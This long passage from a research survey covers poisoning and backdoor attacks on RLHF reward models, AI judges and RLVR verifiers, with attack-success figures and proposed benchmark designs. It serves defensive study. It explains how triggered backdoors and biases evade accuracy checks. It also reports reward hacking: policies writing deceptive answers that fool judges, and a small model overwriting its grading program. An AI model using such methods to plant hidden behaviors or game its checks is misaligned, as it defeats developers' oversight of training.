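Rando and Tramèr qualify their claim of robustness. They reused public comparisons, so they couldn't choose prompts to suit the model under attack, and a real attacker might do better. However, they also assumed that nobody checks the labels and that PPO reuses the attacker's prompts, and both assumptions favor the attacker. They tested no model larger than 13B parameters. They released their poisoned models, and a later competition had entrants search for backdoors of this type.

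Most studies of poisoned reward models use base models from 2023 or earlier. In the newest replication, Sanderson and colleagues used Llama-3 and Qwen3 and saw almost no effect from poisoned preference data alone. Their main results are based on the policy's answers, so it isn't clear whether the reward model failed to learn the trigger or the policy failed to learn from the reward model. In their caption, they also attribute this result to the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, which they elsewhere describe as resistant even to the combined attack. If that is right, the result is weak evidence about larger models.

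Some newer work on "RLHF" doesn't help answer this question, because the term there also covers DPO. The main pipeline of Dutta and colleagues, for example, has no separate reward model.

### Amplification by best-of-N training

Best-of-N training is an alternative to PPO for training a policy on a reward model's scores. The policy writes $N$ answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and the policy trains on the chosen answers as in SFT. The process can then repeat.

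*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 32 answers per prompt and three rounds. The payload was a positive or negative mention of one of six companies, groups or organizations. The attack poisoned 1% of the pairs in SHP and 4.6% in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and also added payload responses to the SFT data. It used no trigger, so it planted a bias rather than a backdoor in the strict sense. The reward model had 3 billion parameters and the policy had 11 billion.

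The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset, where success meant that the payload appeared increasingly often and reached at least 10% of prompts. For all six targets on HH-RLHF, the positive version reached at least 95%. These figures count the payload only in the highest-ranked answer, so they can overstate how often the policy would produce it in a single answer. When a clean reward model ranked the answers after the first round, the payload seldom appeared in the top answer, although the policy was already producing it.

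Baumgärtner and colleagues measured the poison's strength by how often the reward model scored a payload response above the response people had originally preferred. Stronger poison correlated with more payloads in the policy's answers, and the correlation grew with each round. With one exception, the attack failed whenever this measure was below 82.8%. The attack always succeeded when the policy wrote the payload in more than 5.3% of its samples before best-of-N training began.

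The second threshold makes sense mathematically. If a policy writes the payload in a share $q$ of its answers, the chance that at least one of $N$ answers contains it is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

With $q$ = 5.3% and $N$ = 32, a reward model that always picked the payload could put it in 82% of the next round's training examples. If the policy wrote the payload only once in 10,000 answers, the figure would be 0.3%. One round can't multiply the payload's frequency by more than $N$, however bad the reward model is.

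The exact thresholds probably won't hold elsewhere, because they come from 24 combinations in which the SFT data was also poisoned. The reward model's figure also needs to be compared with that of an otherwise identical model trained on clean data. On SHP, even the clean reward model scored the payload response higher in 65% of pairs, perhaps because a language model wrote that response and Reddit users wrote the alternative. On HH-RLHF, the clean figure was only 22%.

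### Why ordinary accuracy misses the problem

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out preference pairs, which rarely contain the trigger or the payload. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments on HH-RLHF, reward models averaged 71.8% accuracy on such pairs both with and without poisoned training data.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, found a similar result with a real trigger. They poisoned 1% of the training examples for reward models based on a small GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. Averaged over four datasets, the trigger made the models score the worse response higher in 86% to 90% of test pairs, while ordinary accuracy fell by about two points for GPT-2 and less than one for LLaMA. Both triggers were expressions of praise, which might also raise a clean reward model's scores, and Shen and colleagues don't report a clean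 model's results with the triggers. They also doubt that attackers could often access the training data, because most institutions guard it carefully.

Shen and colleagues put the trigger in the response, not in the prompt. This changes what a policy could learn, because a policy can write the trigger into its own responses, whereas only a user can add one to a prompt. During PPO, the reward model would then reward the policy for using the trigger in every answer, and the result would look like reward hacking. They didn't test this, because they didn't train a policy on their backdoored reward models.

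Their main experiment had no attacker, but it shows that a reward model's behavior can change considerably while its ordinary accuracy barely changes. They gave a reward model extra training on pairs of similar questions with different answers. Its ordinary accuracy on Stack Exchange data rose only from 67.3% to 67.9%, but its accuracy at matching the right answer to each question rose from 50.1% to 60.9%. Human raters then scored the answers of a policy trained on this reward model at 57.8% for usefulness, compared with 50.9% for a policy trained on the standard one.

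### Poisoning without an added trigger

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who can only flip labels and wants a reward model to favor one particular response. They used a Bradley–Terry reward model based on LLaMA-7B and a safety dataset of about 30,000 pairs. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, was enough to make the clean model's lowest-scoring response score highest.

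This attack also carried over easily to the policy. A policy trained with RLHF chose the target response 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped and 99% with 5%, compared with less than 1% without an attack. Rando and Tramèr needed 5% to see any effect, but they wanted the policy to comply with every harmful request, not to favor one response. Wu, Wang and colleagues' attack was also easier because their dataset repeats many prompts and responses. They ran the language-model experiment only once, and the policy test used a randomly chosen target instead of the lowest-scoring one. In two of their three simulated robot tasks, the success rate was only slightly above 50% with 10% of labels flipped.

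An attacker may not need dishonest labels. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) attacks reward models for image generators with images that look harmless to annotators but resemble the attacker's target in the model's internal representation. The annotators label the images honestly, so an audit of their labels would find nothing wrong.

An attacker can also compromise a reward model through the software that trains it. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, imagine a platform that accepts a user's preference data, flips labels on one topic, and then trains the reward model and policy. The user's copy of the data stays clean, so inspecting it wouldn't reveal the attack. They tested this with 6,192 preference pairs, a quarter of which contained hate speech.

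Flipping a quarter of the hate-speech pairs, or about 6% of the dataset, lowered the accuracy of a GPT-2 reward model from 66.7% to 65.6%. Flipping all of them lowered it to 63.4%. A user would probably overlook the smaller drop, but might notice a problem by testing each topic separately. The scores that a clean reward model gave the policies' answers also changed, though not consistently across model sizes. Entezami and Naseh report distributions of scores but not the share of hateful answers, and all their models had fewer than 1 billion parameters. The experiment is therefore more useful as a reason to check the training software than as an estimate of the harm.

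### What a benchmark should report

A benchmark should test the reward model on the same pairs with and without the trigger. For each pair, let

$$m = r_\phi(p,y_w)-r_\phi(p,y_l), \qquad m_t = r_\phi(p+\text{trigger},y_w)-r_\phi(p+\text{trigger},y_l)$$

Four measures then follow the attack from the reward model to the policy.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Clean pairwise accuracy | Share of pairs with $m>0$ |
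| Triggered reversal rate | Among pairs with $m>0$, the share with $m_t<0$ |
| Triggered margin | The average and spread of $m_t$ |
| Transfer to the policy | The policy's trigger effect, divided by the reversal rate in excess of the clean twin's |

The clean twin is needed for comparison because adding any text to a prompt will reverse some close rankings. The policy's trigger effect is calculated as it is for label flipping, with any rise in the clean twin subtracted. Transfer divides a share of answers by a share of pairs, so it isn't a true proportion, and it can exceed 100% if training amplifies the bias. The benchmark should therefore report both shares as well.

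The margin shows how hard the scores push the policy. Developers often rescale rewards before PPO, so the benchmark should report margins on the scale that PPO uses, along with $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty. Rando and Tramèr normalized their margins before plotting them, so readers can't calculate how hard the scores pushed the policy.

### When the reward model reverses but the policy doesn't

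Suppose each of 1,000 test pairs contains one response that praises Brindle and a better one that doesn't. Without the trigger, a poisoned reward model ranks 800 pairs correctly. Adding the trigger reverses 720 of those rankings, or 90%. In the clean twin, the trigger reverses 2% of correct rankings.

The policy trained on the poisoned reward model praises Brindle in 7 of 1,000 answers with the trigger and 1 of 1,000 without it. A policy trained on the clean twin does so in 1 of 1,000 with or without the trigger. The trigger effect is 0.6 percentage points, and transfer is 0.6/88, or about 0.7%.

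The KL penalty alone could explain this. Suppose the triggered margin is −0.2, so the reward model scores praise for Brindle 0.2 higher than the alternatives. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of praise by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4. This raises the rate of praise from 1 answer in 1,000 to about 7 in 1,000. With $\beta = 0.02$, the multiplier would be about 22,000, and from the same starting rate the ideal policy would praise Brindle in 96% of its answers. The reversal rate is 90% in both cases, so predicting the outcome also requires the margin and $\beta$.

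The policy might also never write the payload during training. Suppose the starting policy praises Brindle once in 1,000 answers and the margin is −1, which would again take the ideal policy to 96% with $\beta = 0.1$. If PPO samples one answer to each of 2,000 triggered prompts, the reward model will score about two answers that praise Brindle. If the starting rate is one in 100,000, there is a 98% chance that it will score none. Poisoned SFT data would raise the starting rate, which may be why it made Sanderson and colleagues' attack work. Researchers can check for this problem by counting the payloads among the answers sampled during training.

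There are other possible causes:

- The PPO prompts may not contain the trigger, which researchers can check by counting.
- The reward model may score some third kind of answer above both responses in the test pairs. To find out, researchers can have it score the policy's own answers alongside versions with the payload added.
- Training may have stopped too early. In that case, the payload rate should still be rising at the last few checkpoints.

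A benchmark could also include a control that replaces the poisoned reward model's score with the clean reward model's score plus a fixed bonus for the payload when the trigger is present. If the policy doesn't learn the payload from this reward either, the problem is in the reinforcement learning setup, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether the poisoned reward model is dangerous.

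## What happens when the AI that gives feedback is compromised?

A compromised AI judge produces wrong labels or scores, and a policy trained on them can pick up the same bias. Researchers have traced how altering a judge's instructions affects the trained policy, and have also seen policies learn to fool uncompromised judges. No published experiment found so far has traced the effect of a judge's triggered backdoor on the trained policy.

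In a system like *Constitutional AI* (2022), where a judge model applies written principles, an attacker has three possible points of attack.

| Point of attack | What the attacker must control | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's weights | Its training data or the copy a developer downloads, plus some way to get the trigger into the judged text | The history of the weights and training data, and a clean judge's verdicts on the same pairs |
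| The text the judge reads | Part of a response | The exact text judged, and new verdicts with the suspect passages removed |
| The judge's instructions | Editing rights to the rubric or principles | A copy of the instructions stored with each label, and new verdicts under the earlier version |

Attacks on a judge's weights and attacks on the text it reads can look alike, because a trigger is also text. A clean judge built from the same base model would not respond to the trigger, but misleading text could still cause it to err. Hillel and colleagues exploited ratings from human users, which bypass the judge. In RLVR, judges that check answers act as verifiers.

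### A judge with a backdoor

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 100,000 examples to act as a judge that scores answers from 1 to 5. They also trained a second model, the candidate, to include the trigger in every answer. The attacker controls both the judge and the model it scores.

That assumption suits a leaderboard, where a company enters its own model and wants a high score. It is less suited to AI feedback, because the developer's own models usually write the responses and there is no reason to expect the trigger in them. But a user could put the trigger in a question. When Tong and colleagues tried this, the judge gave the top score to 60% of answers, compared with 94% when the trigger was in the answer.

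They tested three levels of access. The table shows results for a rare-word trigger with 10% of the judge's training data poisoned, based on answers to 80 questions.

| Access | What the attacker chooses | Average score, clean judge | Average score, poisoned judge | Top scores from poisoned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Text that the judge's developer may collect | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1% |
| Partial | Text and its score, but not which examples to poison | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25% |
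| Full | Everything, including the finished weights | 1.51 | 4.90 | 94% |

GPT-4o-mini gave the triggered answers about 1.6 on average, so their quality didn't justify the higher scores. With full access, poisoning 1% of the data, or about 1,000 examples, raised the average score from 1.4 to 4.6. With minimal access, only the rare-word trigger raised the score. Triggers based on writing style or sentence structure slightly lowered it.

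Preference labels come from comparing two answers, so the test with a pairwise judge is the most relevant. When the attacker had full access, the poisoned judge chose the attacker's answer 95% of the time, up from 22.5%. With partial access, the attack didn't work at all. The full-access attack also cut the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary comparisons from 79% to 54%. A judge that does little better than chance would probably fail a developer's first check, though Tong and colleagues call the drop slight.

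They also poisoned 10% of the training data for a small toxicity judge, which screens prompts for harmful content. The poisoned judge passed toxic prompts as safe 89% of the time according to the abstract, but 82.9% according to the results table. The clean judge passed 45.0%, so the poison added about 38 percentage points to the table's figure.

The best defense Tong and colleagues tested was model merging. They averaged the weights of a scoring judge and a pairwise judge, both fine-tuned from the same base model and both poisoned. In the full-access setting, the share of top scores fell from 94% to zero, and agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose from 45% to 54%. They think averaging dilutes the backdoor. Further fine-tuning on clean data was nearly as effective, reducing the share of top scores to 6%.

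However, merging did not reduce the smaller score inflation under minimal access, and the published defense results cover only the rare-word trigger. They also don't cover an attacker who planned for merging. Tong and colleagues never trained a policy on the judge's verdicts, so *BadJudge* can't show whether the wrong scores would change another model's behavior.

### Text that misleads a sound judge

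Most research on judge security studies judges that work normally until they read a misleading text. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) screened 863 works and reviewed 45. Eight of these attack the judge, six of them through the text it reads. The other two are *BadJudge* and a study of altered rubrics.

Attack success rates vary widely. In one study the review covers, the judge's robustness shifted by up to 40 percentage points when only its prompt template changed. In another, a committee of seven different models reduced attack success to between 10% and 19%. The review may miss work by newer groups, because it included preprints only if at least one author had over 5,000 citations. Nearly all the results it summarizes concern wrong verdicts, and only the rubric study also reports on a policy trained on those verdicts.

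Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, did train policies, but without an attacker. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. The smaller judges then scored policies during GRPO. Some of these judges reasoned before giving a score and others didn't. Both kinds agreed with the gold standard about equally on a fixed test set, but training with them produced very different policies.

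Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges earned rising scores from those judges while the gold-standard judge's scores fell, a familiar form of reward hacking. Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored well with both their training judges and the gold-standard judge by learning to write deceptive answers. The gold-standard judge gave these answers high scores even though its instructions included a rule against answers designed to win them. One policy based on Llama-3.1-8B won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A benchmark therefore can't treat a stronger AI judge as ground truth.

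### Altered instructions

Developers have long known that the wording of the principles might matter. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested whether one broad principle could replace a detailed list, and trained a policy on the resulting feedback. An attacker could exploit any dependence on wording by editing the instructions.

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, searched for rubric edits that preserved the accuracy of an AI judge, Qwen3-14B, on a benchmark but lowered it on other data. In four tests, the judge's benchmark accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point, while its accuracy on the other data fell by 5 to 28 points. In blind comparisons, human and AI reviewers tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals, so reading a rubric may not expose the attack.

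Ding and colleagues then had the judge label pairs under the original and edited rubrics, and trained policies on each set of labels with DPO. When they trained and tested Llama-3-8B on the data where the judge had become less accurate, the edited-rubric policy won 40% of comparisons on helpfulness and 42% on harmlessness. Equal policies would each win 50%. DeepSeek-V3 had both edited the rubrics and decided these comparisons, but separate reward models gave similar results.

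The harmlessness policy did even worse when trained and tested on the benchmark data, winning 34%. The judge's accuracy on the benchmark had risen slightly under the edited rubric. Two sets of labels can be equally accurate but wrong about different pairs, so developers need to compare the labels as well as the accuracy.

Ordinary rewriting of a rubric can also make the judge less accurate. In one helpfulness test, rubrics generated without any feedback on their performance lowered the judge's accuracy by 4.7 points, about half as much as the attack did. Ding and colleagues trained no policies on the labels the judge produced with those rubrics, so it is unclear how much more the attack harms a trained policy than a careless edit does.

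Two other experiments used judges with a hidden preference for an animal. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) told a judge to love a certain animal and had it choose between number sequences written by a neutral model. They then used DPO to train one copy of the neutral model on the judge's labels and another on the same labels reversed. The first copy gave the animal a higher probability on 96% of test questions for lions, 82% for cats and 52% for pandas.

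These labels came from the judge's internal probabilities. When the same judge output its verdict as text, which is more common, the effect for all three animals was in the opposite direction from the one expected.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found a similar effect with GRPO. They gave judges a preference through instructions or fine-tuning, and the policy wrote only made-up words or numbers. The preference reached the policy in 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, judge, text type and animal pair. When they removed the difference between the two judges' scores in two of those combinations, the effect disappeared.

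The effects were small, and none reached the threshold when the judge came from a different model family. Neither experiment used a trigger, but they show that a judge's preference can fail to transfer to the policy, so a wrong verdict is weak evidence of harm to the policy.

### The missing experiment

Six searches of preprints found no study in which a language-model judge with a triggered backdoor supplied the labels or scores for training a policy, and none that followed text planted by an attacker from a judge's verdict to a trained policy. The searches didn't cover news or the wider web, and companies may have run such tests privately. In the closest case involving a trigger, Rando and Tramèr poisoned human labels to corrupt a reward model.

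The missing experiment needs two judges that are identical except that one has a backdoor. Both would label the same pairs, and researchers would train a copy of the same policy on each set of labels. The pairs proposed for testing label flips, in which one response mentions Brindle and a topic is the trigger, would work here too.

Researchers can combine the two judges' labels in four ways to find out which changed labels matter. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pairs concern the trigger topic. The numbers below are invented.

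| Labels on the trigger topic | Labels on other topics | Favor Brindle, trigger topic | Favor Brindle, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean judge | Clean judge | 50% | 50% |
| Backdoored twin | Backdoored twin | 90% | 52% |
| Backdoored twin | Clean judge | 90% | 50% |
| Clean judge | Backdoored twin | 50% | 52% |

If a policy praises Brindle on the trigger topic only when the twin labeled that topic, those labels caused the behavior. The judge's trigger effect is (90 − 52) − (50 − 50), or 38 percentage points. Researchers can calculate the policy's trigger effect from its answers in the same way and report both together. They should then restore half of the changed labels and repeat the test to see whether the behavior weakens.

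The poison budget needs to include both the number of poisoned examples that trained the judge and the number of labels the judge changed. Here the twin changed at least 400 labels on the trigger topic, or 4% of the dataset.

Each comparison should pair two policies with the same starting weights and random seed. In Kim and Choi's experiments, the changes common to both policies in a pair varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the effect of the judge's preference. An unpaired comparison could easily miss an effect that small.

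Training on each of the four label sets with five seeds takes 20 DPO runs, or about 40 GPU-hours at two GPU-hours per run. A second stage should have the judges score the policy's own answers during GRPO, because fixed pairs can't show whether the policy finds new answers that the twin overrates.

Testing the other two kinds of compromise requires only one judge. It can label the pairs under the original and altered instructions, as in Ding and colleagues' study, or with and without the planted misleading passages. Researchers must remove those passages before training, or the policy could learn from the text itself.

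### Could recorded derivations supply the ground truth?

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) proposes a way to make AI labels easier to inspect. A language model first records facts about the prompt and each response, such as the topic and whether the response is a refusal. Eight fixed rules turn these facts into a verdict on each response, and a fixed ranking of verdicts determines which response is preferred. Lyu and Rahmani reproduced all 465 labels in their training set from the stored records, without running the model again.

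These records would help investigators locate some attacks. An edited rule would be visible, and a label changed afterward wouldn't match its derivation. The model also assigns the facts about the prompt before it sees any response, so misleading text in a response could alter the facts about that response but not those about the prompt.

A backdoored model would be harder to catch. It could record a false fact whenever the trigger appears, and the rules would reproduce the same wrong label every time. Even without an attack, the recorded facts contained many errors. On 182 prompts where a clear majority of human raters agreed, the model wrongly recorded a request for step-by-step instructions 43 times. Lyu and Rahmani didn't check the facts about responses against human judgments.

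A benchmark should therefore take its ground truth about the attack from how the researchers built the twin. Derivations could also explain why a label changed, but only if the list of facts covers the payload. Lyu and Rahmani's list, for example, has no entry for praising a brand. Researchers would still need human labels on a sample of pairs to show which judge was right.

### Separating the attack from ordinary bias

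*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias". A judge can make the same mistake consistently, which can look like poisoning. Known biases include favoring longer answers, answers in a certain position, and the judge's own writing. If mentioning Brindle makes an answer longer, even a clean judge may prefer it. The two responses should therefore be similar in length, and each judge should see every pair in both orders.

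Two honest labelers can also produce different policies. Lyu and Rahmani trained one model twice on the same 443 pairs, once with labels from their rules and once with labels directly from the language model. The two sets of labels differed on 93 pairs. Over five paired seeds, the policy trained on the rule-based labels refused 40.5% of harmless prompts and the other refused 45.6%, a gap of 5.1 percentage points with no attacker involved. The missing experiment therefore needs a fifth set of labels, from a second clean judge trained with a different seed, just as the label-flipping test needs a second group of honest annotators.

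The backdoored twin may also be a worse judge in general, as *BadJudge*'s pairwise judge was. Its extra errors could make a policy less helpful on every topic, with or without the trigger. That damage would be visible in the policy trained on the clean judge's labels for the trigger topic and the twin's labels for other topics.

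## How can reinforcement learning tasks and verifiers be poisoned?

An attacker could tamper with the prompts, the reference answers or tests, or the verifier used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Researchers have planted a backdoor through the prompts alone, while the verifier worked correctly. Two searches of preprints found no study in which an attacker alters a verifier's code to plant a backdoor in a language model.

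The four cases in the table differ in whether a correct verifier with correct reference answers would have given different rewards. This determines whether investigators can find the fault by rescoring the same answers.

| Fault | Example | Would a correct verifier give different rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned prompts | A math problem comes with a request to praise Brindle, and a model that declines usually misses the reward | No |
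| Wrong reference answers or tests | The answer key lists Brindle as the answer to questions about other coffee brands | Yes |
| Altered verifier code | The program accepts wrong answers if they praise Brindle | Yes |
| Model-based verifier that accepts empty answers | A judge model accepts an answer that contains only a punctuation mark | Yes |

### One false acceptance in a group of eight

GRPO, the usual algorithm for RLVR, scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If the verifier gives a reward of 1 to $k$ of $G$ answers and 0 to the rest, the advantages are

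$$\hat{A}_{\text{accepted}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{rejected}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

If all eight answers to a prompt are wrong but the verifier accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each.

| Answers accepted, out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
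| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

If the verifier accepts all eight answers sampled for a prompt, every reward equals their mean and the prompt provides no training signal. A false acceptance therefore pushes the policy hardest on difficult prompts, where few other answers earn a reward. Benchmarks should report results by prompt difficulty for this reason.

### Poisoned prompts and an honest verifier

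Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 poisoned prompts to each of three training sets, which held 8,000 math problems, 13,000 science questions and 10,000 coding tasks. The poisoned prompts made up about 2% of the data on average. Each one combined an ordinary task with a harmful request so that a model would usually earn the reward only if it complied with the harmful request. The verifier correctly checked the answer to the ordinary task but could not detect that the model had also done something harmful.

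The table shows attack success rates (ASR) with the trigger, averaged over five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Training | Math | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original models) | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Clean tasks only | 15.3% | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Clean tasks and 200 poisoned prompts | 70.9% | 66.8% | 69.3% |

The average rise was 55 percentage points over the original models and 54 over the clean twins. The abstract of *Backdoors in RLVR* gives 73%, which doesn't match the paper's results table. The attack worked about equally well on training sets of different sizes when the number of poisoned prompts stayed the same.

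Ordinary checks would have missed the attack. The poisoned models scored within 1.4 points of their clean counterparts on their training subjects, and within 0.6 points on a separate measure of safety without the trigger. For Llama-3-8B, clean training alone lowered that safety score by four to five points, so anyone comparing the poisoned model with the original would have mistaken damage from ordinary RLVR for an effect of the poison. However, the safety score isn't a false trigger rate, so readers can't calculate the trigger effect from the main results.

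The trigger also works partly as an ordinary jailbreak. On the JailbreakBench test set, it raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B complied with from 2% to 18% before poisoning. After poisoning, the figure was 59%. An evaluator who compared 59% with 2% would credit the poison with 16 percentage points that came from the trigger's wording alone.

A budget of 200 prompts also doesn't fully describe an attack, because success depends on which prompts are chosen. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the policy sometimes shows, and Guo and colleagues chose their prompts accordingly. When they left out one selection step, success on JailbreakBench fell from 59% to 9%. Two benchmarks with 200 poisoned prompts each could therefore give opposite results unless they use the same prompts.

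Guo and colleagues also compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 50 poisoned SFT examples matched the ASR of 200 poisoned RLVR prompts on familiar kinds of request. But on two test sets of harmful agent tasks and risky code, the RLVR backdoor succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 39% for an SFT backdoor with 200 examples. After CROW, a defense that also appears in BackdoorLLM, was applied, the SFT backdoor had an ASR of 23.5% and the RLVR backdoor 61%. These gaps are large, but the exact figures are uncertain because the comparison is labeled as using the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, while its starting ASR matches the main results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

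The attack also worked on a small reasoning model, whose ASR rose from 22.5% to 84.2% after training on math. The longest chains of reasoning had a slightly higher ASR than the shortest. The harmful content tended to come at the end, so an evaluator who reads only the start of an answer could miss it.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger is a long set of instructions, which makes it easier to detect than a rare word. They also say the method is currently impractical for tasks such as sentiment analysis. Their results show that prompts can carry a jailbreak backdoor, but not that prompts could make a model praise a coffee brand.

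### Is GRPO safe by construction?

Sanderson and colleagues call GRPO essentially robust to preference poisoning "by construction". That claim is compatible with Guo and colleagues' result because the two concern different inputs. GRPO with a rule-based verifier has no preference labels to flip, but someone still has to supply its prompts.

The sampled answers are another input, and in decentralized GRPO some come from untrusted computers. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) describes how a malicious participant can put unwanted text inside an otherwise correct answer. An honest verifier accepts the answer, and here too a second verifier would agree, so training reinforces the unwanted text along with the solution.

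### How much do wrong rewards matter?

Wrong reference answers are common even without an attacker, and researchers disagree about how much harm they do. Some have reported that RLVR tolerates a lot of error. In the experiment with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, the model lost only about four points. Shao and colleagues trained a model entirely on answers labeled as incorrect, and it came within 5% of a cleanly trained model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

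In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of those "incorrect" answers by hand and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the original checker had missed equivalent ones in a different format. After a fuller check with language models and human review, they removed 16.4% of the dataset. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.5 to 10 points lower when trained on the rest than when trained on clean data. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

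Zhu and Kang then tested real mistakes, using 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries. They found that 372 of the examples (62%) needed correcting. Models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than models trained on the originals. In the math experiments, five modified training algorithms, including one designed for noisy rewards, failed to make up for wrong answers.

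Gupta and Joshi resolve most of this dispute by separating two kinds of error. For errors that depend only on whether an answer is right, let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns more than a wrong one, on average, by

$$J = (1-\rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

Flipping 40% of rewards at random gives $J = 0.2$, so the reward signal is weak but still correct on average. Flipping 50% gives $J = 0$, and the model learns nothing. The formula only roughly predicts how a particular model will behave, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, even though $J$ was still 0.4.

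Zhu and Kang took their wrong answers from the base model's own mistakes instead of choosing them at random. The model earned 149% more reward on average while training on these answers than while training on clean data, so RLVR was reinforcing errors that the model already tended to make.

### Why random noise can't stand in for an attacker

Suppose the verifier accepts exactly one of eight wrong answers to each prompt, and one of the eight praises Brindle. If the verifier picks which answer to accept at random, the one that praises Brindle gets +2.65 an eighth of the time and −0.38 otherwise. These average to zero, so training does not consistently favor the praise. If the verifier always accepts the answer that praises Brindle, that answer gets +2.65 every time. The verifier's error rate and $J$ are the same in both cases.

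Gupta and Joshi cover experiments on controlled arithmetic tasks in which the harm from a planted verifier fault depended on how often the policy already produced the rewarded feature and how much extra reward that feature earned. When the fault rewarded the feature only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit the fault.

Zhu and Kang's noise isn't a good substitute either. It lowers accuracy generally, whereas an attacker usually wants accuracy to stay high so nobody investigates. Guo and colleagues' poisoned models would have passed any noise-tolerance test that measured only accuracy on math problems.

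### Wrong answers chosen by an attacker

*Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning under targeted poisoning. Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, picks an answer from a fixed list instead of writing text. Wang, Zhu and colleagues poisoned NanoJev, a separate open model with about 0.6 billion parameters that works similarly. The target task was to send a customer's message to one of three support teams, and the payload was to choose the attacker's team.

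In the reinforcement learning runs, the attacker added a trigger to some messages and replaced the correct answer with the attacker's team. The reward program then compared the model's choice with this wrong answer. This attack poisons the reference answers and leaves the reward program unchanged. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for two triggers. Before poisoning, the ASR was 2%.

| Poison rate | SFT, rare word | Reinforcement learning, rare word | SFT, familiar name | Reinforcement learning, familiar name |
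|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.1% | 82.8% | 89.0% | 98.2% |
| 10% | 92.9% | 96.4% | 100% | 100% |

Reinforcement learning worked slightly better for the attacker at the lower poison rate, but this is weak evidence that it is easier to poison. The target task had at most 75 test messages, so a 7-point gap is about five messages. The poison rate also understates the attacker's share of the relevant data, because all 50 poisoned records at the 5% rate concerned the target task, which had only 375 clean training records. There was no unpoisoned model with the same fine-tuning to compare against, and the attacker controlled the whole training process.

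The result is also weak evidence about models that write text, because NanoJev chose among only three answers and was likely to try the attacker's answer eventually. A language model might never write the payload during training. That difference could explain why SFT needed fewer poisoned examples in Guo and colleagues' experiments but not in Wang and colleagues'. NanoJev was also trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm than GRPO, and with a reward that penalized confident mistakes.

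### Altered verifier code

The experiments closest to poisoned verifier code either plant a fault without a hidden trigger or let the policy change the code. The first kind includes the arithmetic experiments with planted faults and the degraded verifiers in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. In an experiment of the second kind, which Gupta and Joshi also cover, a small model could overwrite the program that graded its code. By the end of training, it did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. These results make it likely that a policy would learn from a planted shortcut, but they don't show whether the shortcut could produce a backdoor that stays hidden until triggered.

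Theory from outside language models suggests that some attacks on rewards will be too expensive. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, study an attacker who watches a learner and changes its rewards to make it follow a target policy. They measure the cost as

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|r_{h,t}-\hat{r}_{h,t}\right|$$

where $r_{h,t}$ is the true reward at step $h$ of episode $t$, $\hat{r}_{h,t}$ is the reward the learner receives, and there are $T$ episodes of $H$ steps. An attack counts as affordable if its cost grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

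Their test checks whether the attacker can reshape the rewards so that the target action beats every alternative by a positive margin, while leaving the reward for the target action itself unchanged. If so, the attacker only has to alter rewards when the learner chooses another action, which happens less and less often. If no such rewards exist, the total change the attacker must make to the rewards keeps growing with the length of training, even against a learner with no defenses. The proof requires rewards and state changes that are linear in a fixed set of features, so the result may not hold for a language model. Still, it suggests that a failed attack may reflect the training task rather than the model's robustness, and that a benchmark should include several tasks.

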